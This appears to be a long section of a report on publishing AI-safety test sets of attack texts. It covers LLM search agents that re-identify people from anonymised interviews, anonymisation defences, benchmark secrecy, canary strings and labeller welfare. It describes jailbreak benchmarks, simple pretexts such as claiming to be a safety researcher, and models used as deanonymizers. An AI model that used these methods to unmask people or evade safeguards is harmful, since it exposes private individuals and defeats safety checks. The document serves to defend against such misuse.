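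The second dataset, HIKARI, failed these checks. In its 16,009 log entries, the team found three strings that looked like email addresses, 191 file paths of a kind that can contain user names, and 10,177 occurrences of public internet addresses. About 57% of the distinct names, addresses and similar values occurred only once. Some of these findings may be harmless. The team describes them as reasons for review, not confirmed leaks, but it kept the dataset private.

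Investigators need HIKARI's consistent names to follow an intruder from one computer to the next, but outsiders can also use them to connect records. For a public version, the team proposes generating substitute names with a secret key that changes with every release, so that nobody can match names across releases.

A scan of the 200 released incidents for forbidden terms found none, but an automated check can find only what somebody thought to list. Human readers might notice a sentence that identifies a person without naming them, but nobody reports having tried to identify anyone from the finished records. The two clean reviews therefore support only what the researchers claim, which is pseudonymisation under a stated procedure, not formal anonymity.

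### What re-identification studies found

Measuring how often re-identification succeeds requires texts linked to known people. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 such texts. They started with people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an interview in which the person discusses using AI at work. The generation instructions and a later review removed names and most other direct identifiers. Wen and Li then used other models to try to identify each speaker, with up to ten web searches per interview. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the speakers.

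Wen and Li tested further protection on 143 interviews, drawn from those that at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified. After masking with Presidio, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of them. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of years. Other methods worked better:

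| Treatment | Speakers identified, average of 12 set-ups | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking and paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as risky | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Plausible false details | 34.2% | 56.6% |

False details, a form of replacement, prevented every set-up from finding the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In the other 99, at least one model still found the right person. Several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

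The 85.3% figure may be too low for all 12 models combined. It is also the rate for the best single model, so it is right for the group only if no other model identified anyone whom that one missed. However, the sample seems to have been easy. Several set-ups identified more than 95% of its speakers before masking, whereas the best set-up identified 48.3% of all 822 speakers, which is at most 78% of the 506 whom any model identified. Every interview was also built from web pages about its speaker, so there was always something online to match.

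Real interviews produced far fewer matches. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Wen and Li had models try four times to identify each interviewee, and counted a match when at least three attempts named the same person. They found 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the right answers, so some of the 43 may be wrong and the models may have missed others.

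Two earlier studies of the same interviews reported much higher percentages, mainly because they tried to identify only scientists who had talked about their past research, a smaller and more promising group. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, judged that their system had correctly identified 9 of 33. As a share of all 125 scientists in the collection, the results are 4.8% and 7.2%.

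Li's attempts cost less than $0.50 each and took about four minutes. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A publisher of attack records can't give the same answer, because the target of an attack hasn't agreed to the release.

Xin and colleagues studied a different threat, in which someone who knows three facts from a person's record tries to learn more. A program searches for the redacted record that best fits those facts, and a language model estimates how much of the original information that record still contains. With Azure's commercial redaction tool, 74% of the information remained. But the same measure gives only 85% for unredacted text, so the tool lowered the figure by 11 points.

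Those records were patient descriptions from medical exam questions, which usually contain no names to remove. In WildChat, which is more like attack data, the program still picked the right conversation 82% of the time after redaction, compared with 97% before. A stranger couldn't use this method, because they wouldn't know what somebody told a chatbot, but a colleague or former partner might know three such facts.

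Anonymised conversations can reveal other personal details even when they don't reveal a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked an open model to guess three of these facts from the remaining messages. The model's weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

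Place names may partly explain the country result. The paper's introduction says software removed them before the test, but its methods section says this software was used only for a separate count of disclosures. The model's guesses also relied on stereotypes. It identified half of the women as men and didn't place any user aged 45 or over in the right age group. A released log can therefore lead to false conclusions about its users as well as true ones.

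### Whether attack texts reveal less

Most of this evidence comes from long texts. The answers in one of Wen and Li's interviews run to about 800 words, and a chat history can cover years. A one-line insult or a short request for something harmful gives an investigator much less information.

Lermen and colleagues have evidence that people are easier to identify from more text. They tried to match people's posts in a large Reddit film forum with the same people's posts in smaller ones. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were right, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. By this reasoning, a single short attack will usually be safer to publish than an interview.

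However, many attack records are long, and a test set may contain several texts from one account. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, and an attack spread over a conversation can be longer still. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tested what happens when an investigator combines up to 16 texts from one account. Rewriting the texts with a language model kept their meaning but often left the author almost as easy to recognise as in texts with little or no protection. A developer can reduce this risk by taking only one text from each account, but the test set then loses attacks that build up over several messages.

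Short texts can also identify people. The invented insult gives its target's full name, club and meeting day in ten words. In Wen and Li's interviews, the first answer averaged 130 words and contained nearly half of the personal details that came up. The interviewer had begun by asking about the person's work, so an attack of that length will usually reveal less, but a threat to a particular person may reveal more.

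The risk also depends on how original the text is. A jailbreak that hundreds of people copied from a website reveals almost nothing about any one of them. An attack that somebody devised alone is more likely to contain that person's habits of phrasing. Original attacks may therefore be the riskiest records to share, although they are also more valuable in a test because classifiers are less likely to have seen them.

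Once a platform has taken a post down, a search for its exact words will not lead straight to the account, provided that nobody has copied the post elsewhere. This protection could apply to the reported posts in EvoHarmBench. But those posts had got past moderation, so other users had seen them and could recognise them later.

Deleting the original post can't protect someone if its text mentions facts that are public elsewhere. When Wen and Li removed all search results from the Reddit forum where they had found their subjects, the models still identified people from other pages. Three open models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

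### Newer defences

Newer methods look for combinations of clues instead of a fixed list of identifiers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces one called AURA. A model with web search first lists the kinds of detail that might identify the particular speaker. AURA then rewrites the text repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details or a set number of rounds is reached. It compares the result with the original to find which passages had to change. Finally, it returns to the original, writes several alternatives for those passages only, and chooses the version that reveals the least.

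The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Three models re-identified between 26 and 40 of the interviews after Presidio had masked them. The same models re-identified between 0 and 7 after the main versions of AURA had processed them. Even zero out of 53 is compatible with a true re-identification rate of up to 5.5%, and a future model may re-identify more interviews than these three did.

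Anonymisation removed a moderate amount of information. The researchers counted how many combinations of a fact about the speaker and something the speaker said remained in the text. Presidio kept 95.6% of them and AURA kept between 72% and 76%. A method that adds differentially private noise word by word did worse. At ε = 10 per word or word fragment, no model identified anybody, but none of the combinations survived. At ε = 140, 59.3% survived, and the models identified between 4 and 10 people.

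*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) found a steeper trade-off with simpler methods. The benchmark has 514 essays and emails and 8,053 facts, each marked as sensitive or not under written policies. Masking removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the language model, and kept 73% to 85% of the others. The most thorough method, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5 mini, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the others.

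These studies measure usefulness by counting facts, which suits interviews and business emails, but the form of a classifier's test item may matter more than its facts. A rewrite could keep every fact in the message about Daisy and still correct the spelling. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) finds the features of style that identify an author and uses them to guide a rewrite. This reduced the risk of identification for English news articles, but in an attack text, an unusual style may be what disguises the attack. A developer who adopts any of these methods should add the check described earlier and compare the classifier's recall before and after rewriting.

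### Trying to identify people before release

A developer can also attack the anonymised records before anyone else does. Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Privacy to the Test*, propose doing this with two teams. A red team tries to identify people from the data and any public information about the study, and a blue team fixes the weaknesses the red team reports. The teams repeat this until the red team finds nothing important or time runs out.

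They tried it on their own study of 12 privacy experts recruited through a freelancing website. At first, the blue team had only replaced the participants' personal codewords with random numbers. The red team worked out how the researchers had searched the website for participants, looked for people with unusual characteristics, and identified four by name. All four had listed the study in their public profiles. The red team could use the data to learn details that some of them had kept private and see how well they had done on the tasks.

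The blue team replaced countries with larger regions and separated personal characteristics from task results. A second attacker spent about eight hours on the new version. They found two participants through countries still visible in an accompanying document, but couldn't link either to any results with certainty. The blue team then removed the countries and the times of participation. It kept the name of the freelancing website, because readers need it to judge the study.

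The same approach would suit attack records, with search agents on the red team. At Li's price of under $0.50 per attempt, one attempt on each of 5,000 records would cost less than $2,500. Testing only a sample leaves more doubt, because even if a trial on 200 randomly chosen records identifies nobody, up to 1.5% of the full set (75 of 5,000 records) could still be identifiable by the same method.

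A careless trial could expose the people it is meant to protect, because the search agent sends details from the records to outside companies. Running an open model on the developer's own computers reduces this risk, but the web searches still reveal what the agent is looking for. Jansen and colleagues recommend asking participants to consent to such trials, but this is rarely possible with the targets of attacks. Records that fail the trial can stay private or go only to researchers who sign an access agreement.

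### The legal test for anonymous data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer has a strong reason to claim that a test set is anonymous. Under Recital 26, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify a person by any means that the holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use, including singling the person out. Judging which means are reasonably likely requires considering cost, time and technology, including how technology is developing. Data that somebody could link to a person with additional information, such as a private table of substitute names, are pseudonymised and remain personal data.

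Zaman and Garimella note that organisations cite Recital 26 and a US health-privacy rule to justify relying on redaction. The US rule lists identifiers to remove, but the recital has no such list. Under the recital, a developer who has deleted every name still has to ask whether the remaining text identifies somebody.

The re-identification studies bear on that question because an attempt that costs less than $0.50 and takes four minutes is hard to dismiss as too expensive or slow to be likely. This doesn't make every masked attack record personal data. Most of the real interviews produced no verified match, and a copied jailbreak with no personal details may identify nobody. Guessing that a sender is a man from Nigeria doesn't single him out. But a developer can't assume that masking alone meets the test, especially for texts about a particular person.

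Records that were anonymous when a developer published them may become identifiable as models improve or as more information about the same people appears online. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search to identify 42.0% of the speakers in Wen and Li's 143 interviews before any further protection was applied. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

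## How test sets are released, restricted and retired

Even if a test set contains no identifying details, its owner has to decide who may see it. Outsiders need to see the items to check the labels, but developers can train on any items they can read, and attackers can copy them. Owners have five main options.

| Choice | Who can check the labels | Who can train on the items | What misuse it permits |
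|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone can copy the attacks |
| Public sample | Anyone, for the sample | Anyone, for the sample | Anyone can copy the sampled attacks |
| Access on request | Approved applicants | Approved applicants, unless the terms forbid it and they comply | An applicant can lie about their purpose or pass the set on |
| Hidden set run by its owner | The owner and any auditors it admits | The owner, and any company whose servers receive the items during a test | Insiders or those companies can leak the attacks |
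| No release | The owner | The owner | Insiders can leak the attacks |

A hidden set can become public later, but an owner can't recall a published one.

### AILuminate

AILuminate combines three of these choices. This test from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with companies and academics on its board, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to prompts in 12 categories. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons invited six organisations to submit full proposals for supplying the prompts and hired three, which provided roughly equal shares. In half of the prompts, the user asks plainly, and in the other half, the user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The contracts barred suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else.

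MLCommons drew two English sets at random from the resulting pool, a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Each has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Anyone can download 10% of the practice set and request the rest. The official set is confidential, and MLCommons keeps further prompts in reserve to rotate into it.

The rules for the practice set are not entirely clear. In its online summary, MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, whereas Ghosh and colleagues describe only the 10% sample that way. They say the sample has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which allows any use that credits the source, but they also list among their safeguards a licence that forbids training on the sample.

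Drawing the practice and official sets from one pool helps outsiders check the labels in the official set, which they can't read. If 5% of the practice prompts are in the wrong category, the figure for the official set is probably similar. MLCommons' own check for realism was small. Fifteen volunteers looked at 30 to 50 prompts each, across four languages, so they covered at most 750.

A developer could also run the prompts through a safety classifier, but some of them would need new labels. In the category for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a chatbot may answer if it adds a disclaimer, so many of the questions are not harmful in themselves.

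### Comparing practice and hidden scores

A practice set and a hidden set from the same pool can reveal overfitting, which here means that a classifier does better on the items its developer could see than on others of the same kind. Suppose a classifier catches 92% of 1,000 harmful practice items and 84% of 1,000 hidden ones. If the items are independent, the standard error of the difference is

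√(0.92 × 0.08/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.0144,

or 1.44 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is about 5.5 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The random draw also means that the hidden items are no harder on average. The likeliest explanation is that the developer trained on the practice items or kept adjusting the classifier until it did well on them.

Near-copies weaken this check because they add less information than independent items. If each set of 1,000 items carried only as much information as 95 independent ones, as in the earlier example with 50 templates, the same gap would be 1.7 standard errors and could be chance. Near-copies can also hide overfitting. AILuminate's suppliers were allowed to write several variants of one original prompt. If the draw put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set, a classifier that had memorised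 the first might recognise the second, and the gap would shrink. Keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set prevents this.

The gap also disappears if the hidden set leaks and the developer trains on both sets. Comparing scores on the hidden items with scores on reserve items can expose the leak, because a classifier trained on the hidden items will do worse on the reserve items. Ghosh and colleagues list this comparison among the safeguards AILuminate has adopted.

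Comparing test sets drawn from one pool cannot reveal an attack family that the whole pool lacks. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, though with a chatbot rather than a classifier. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B to refuse 2,000 of their synthetic attack prompts, then tested it on 820 harder prompts from the same generator. The share that drew a harmful answer fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. On attacks from another project, it fell only from 44.6% to 19.4%. If a practice set and a hidden set had both come from the AutoRed generator, the chatbot would have looked almost invulnerable on each, with no gap between the two scores.

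### The jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons has a separate benchmark that measures how much worse chatbots do when the AILuminate prompts are disguised with known jailbreaks. A draft, v0.5, came out in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) gives anonymous results for 39 text chatbots, all with downloadable weights. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* likewise reports that three systems earned the second-highest safety grade without naming them.

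Goel and colleagues also withheld the attacks and the names of the papers they came from, and described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. They cite coordinated disclosure, a custom in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and typically waits 30 to 90 days before publishing, to allow time for a repair. The comparison is imperfect because these attacks were already public and the benchmark has no date for revealing them. They also give a stronger reason, which is that a developer who knew which attacks were in the benchmark could prepare for those and neglect the rest.

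The current version is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026. It names the eight systems it tested and gives each an overall grade. It also publishes the broad categories of attack, the scoring rules and its automatic judge's measured error rates. It still withholds the attack texts, the code and the models that make up the judge, but authorised auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions.

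Results for each system on each type of harm are also missing, partly because 24 original prompts per type are too few for precise estimates. Even if a system answered all 24 safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could be as high as 12%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Keeping a test set hidden also limits which systems its owner can test. To test a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, MLCommons would have to send the hidden prompts to that developer, which is one reason v1.0 covers only models with downloadable weights. MLCommons ran those models through a hosting company, Together AI, so the prompts still left its own computers. The owner of a hidden test set for safety classifiers can avoid sending its prompts to another company if it can download the classifier and run it on its own computers.

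### Access on request

EvoHarmBench and AutoRed both restrict access according to the purpose of the research. Jian and colleagues will require researchers to accept terms that limit EvoHarmBench to defensive research. Diao and colleagues will review applications for AutoRed's two datasets, which contain 7,162 attack prompts, and approve only research that promotes language model safety.

It is unclear what EvoHarmBench applicants will receive. In the abstract, the team promises the full data, the evaluation framework and the code. In the ethics statement, the team first says it will release only the framework, then describes a released benchmark that includes the anonymised texts and their labels. If the texts stay private, nobody outside the team can check the labels. Releasing only the framework would also withhold the less dangerous part, since platforms can learn to block a fixed collection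 of texts, whereas the framework produces new evasions.

AutoRed's access restriction has a similar weakness, because the paper includes the instructions used to generate the prompts. An applicant the team rejected could use them with an open model to make a comparable set. The restriction therefore keeps this collection out of general circulation but does much less to limit what an attacker can do.

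Neither rule on permitted purposes clearly forbids training on the test data. Training a classifier to recognise the prompts is defensive research, and Diao and colleagues recommend their data for improving chatbots. An owner who wants a set to remain useful as a test needs a separate term that forbids training on it.

Some of AutoRed's labels also need outside scrutiny. In one published example, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for a pet's infection. Using them may be bad veterinary practice, but the question would count as harmful under few safety classifier policies. The generator was meant to produce indirect prompts, which were then selected by a model trained to predict which ones would draw unsafe answers. A classifier could be right to let many of them through. Only approved applicants can count the doubtful cases, because the paper includes just a handful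 of examples.

### Markers, versions and retirement

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that the owner of a test set puts in every file. Developers who collect training text from the web can search for the string and discard any file that contains it. A tester can also give a language model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. If 16 hexadecimal digits are missing, the chance of guessing them is about one in 18 billion billion, so a model that completes the string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it.

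The string protects only copies that include it, and someone who pastes a few items into a forum will probably leave it out. A model may also train on a marked file without memorising the string, so its failure to complete the string is not evidence that the test set was absent from its training data.

Many safety classifiers return only a label or a score, so they can't complete a string. A test set's owner could instead plant some extra items, choose their labels by tossing a coin and leave them out of the published score. A classifier that has never seen the planted labels will match about half of them. If there are 20, its chance of matching them all is about one in a million. Ghosh and colleagues list planted data of this general kind among the safeguards that AILuminate had not adopted.

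Rotation and relabelling change a test, so a score needs a version number. In the two jailbreak benchmarks, attacks lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in v0.5 and 7.6 points in v1.0. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so without version numbers readers could easily misread the smaller fall as a large improvement in chatbots' resistance. For the three smaller systems in v1.0, the average fall was about 21 points.

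A test set's owner can compare two versions fairly by running the same classifiers on both. If an unchanged classifier catches 85% of the old set and 78% of the new one, and neither set has leaked, the new set is probably harder for it. Without this comparison, a developer who sees a lower score on the new set could wrongly conclude that the classifier has got worse.

Maintainers should retire a test set when it has leaked, when nearly every classifier gets nearly everything right, or when attackers have moved on to methods it doesn't cover. AILuminate's rules require anyone who publishes a result from a retired version to call it "obsolete". Developers may still use the old version internally, and researchers may report new results from it if they also report results from the latest version. Retirement is a good time to publish hidden items that pose little danger, since outsiders can then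 check the labels behind past scores without spoiling a current test.

### Protecting the people who label

Replacing or relabelling test items means somebody has to read more harmful text. Jian and colleagues employed five professional moderators, each with at least a year's experience. They told the moderators what the research was for, warned them about the content and let them leave at any time without penalty. At about 100 texts a day, labelling all 5,002 texts twice would take roughly 100 working days, or 20 per person. They paid the moderators 2.45 yuan per text, or about 240 yuan for an eight-hour day. Piece rates reward people for reading disturbing material faster and taking fewer breaks, so an hourly rate would have been safer.

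Very few people can also end up reading most of the harmful material. For the jailbreak benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers, and then one person labelled the remaining 819, so most of the answers had no second opinion. Owners can set a daily limit, rotate people between categories and offer counselling. They should also publish annotators' code numbers instead of their names, because people who label hate speech may become targets of it.

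### Material that nobody may hold

None of the five choices makes unlawful material lawful. The owner of a hidden test set still possesses its contents, so secrecy is no defence to the offence of possessing advice on sexually abusing children, which the UK government's factsheet describes. Granting an applicant access would put a second person at legal risk.

Testing can also create such material. When jailbreaks disguised the v1.0 prompts about child sexual exploitation, the judge marked 14.8% of the chatbots' answers as violations, and MLCommons keeps records of the answers. Many of the violating answers may be lawful to hold, because an answer can violate the standard by treating abuse as acceptable, even if it gives no instructions. But a tester can't know in advance what a model will write, so they need legal advice before the test starts.

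An organisation with legal authority to hold the material could run the classifier itself and report only the totals. Developers would learn the classifier's recall without receiving any items. Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that totals for named systems would also help organisations that respond to exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them once it can attach margins of error.

### What the documentation should state

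The owner of a test set can describe it in detail without publishing any of its items. The table lists seven things readers need to know and shows how AutoRed's documentation could cover them.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it | AutoRed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Shows whether anyone used the texts in practice | Synthetic prompts, none taken from traffic |
| Generator | Its habits limit the variety of the set | Mistral Large 2, given descriptions of invented people |
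| Selection rule | Largely determines how hard the set is | Prompts that a scoring model expected to work on at least five of six small chatbots |
| Class ratio | Precision, F1 and accuracy depend on it | 7,162 attack prompts and no acceptable ones |
| Intended population | Identifies the traffic that the score should predict | Chatbots in general, not one service |
| Anonymisation steps | Affect both privacy and difficulty | Little need, since the speakers are invented |
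| Known gaps | Warn against reading too much into a high score | Only one-line questions, and no false-positive test |

A test set that states its selection rule should also report how well the selection worked. When Diao and colleagues checked their scoring model at a looser cut-off, 68% of the prompts it accepted had worked on at least four of the six chatbots. The other 32% had worked on three or fewer, so they were easier for chatbots to resist than the rule implies.

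For real texts, the anonymisation entry should state what the owner checked as well as what the software removed. Jian and colleagues used a script to mask names, phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses and account names, removed all metadata from the posts, and had people review a random 10% of the texts. Even if the reviewers found nothing in those roughly 500 texts, about 30 of the 5,002 could still contain an identifying detail. The script is most likely to have missed disguised contact details, such as the invented name "D4isy".

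### Openness and secrecy

People who favour open release want others to be able to repeat a test and find its mistakes. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires attack submissions to be open for this reason. Many of the labelling errors in safety benchmarks were found only because outsiders could read the items.

The error rates published for v1.0's automatic judge can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. According to the paper, the judge wrongly marks 37.9% of safe answers as violations and correctly marks 83.6% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would mark at least 37.9% of any large set of answers, even if every answer were safe. Yet it marked only 18.7% of answers to the disguised prompts and 11.1% of answers to the plain ones. The error rates come from 859 answers that people labelled, which perhaps included more borderline cases than the full benchmark. Outsiders can't check this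 because MLCommons withholds both the answers and the judge.

Secrecy also leaves outsiders dependent on the owner's honesty. MLCommons discovered after the tests that one of the eight systems had helped to generate one of the attacks, which may have made that system look weaker than it is. MLCommons disclosed the mistake, but few others could have found it. A Google DeepMind researcher co-wrote the paper, and the benchmark grades two Google models. This is a good reason for independent audits, though it is not evidence of bias. The outside review that the paper mentions so far covered the attack code and was done by an MLCommons member organisation.

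Supporters of secrecy reply that an open test becomes a poor measure of safety because developers can train on its public prompts and tune their systems to satisfy its public judge, which raises scores without making the systems safer. Published attacks also save criminals time, and developers can't fix every downloaded copy of a model. MLCommons therefore considers the worst realistic harm from each release instead of the typical harm, and treats every release as irreversible.

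The risk of cheating is a convincing reason to keep a test secret while it is in use, but not after it is retired. Whether the risk of misuse justifies secrecy depends on the item. Anyone can write a blunt request for something illegal, so keeping thousands of them secret forever protects almost nobody. But if a way of disguising requests still gets past widely used classifiers, the test's owner has good reason to withhold it until developers have had time to respond. For attacks that are already in published papers, the case for permanent secrecy is weak, because determined attackers can find them and most of the people shut out are researchers who want to check the results.
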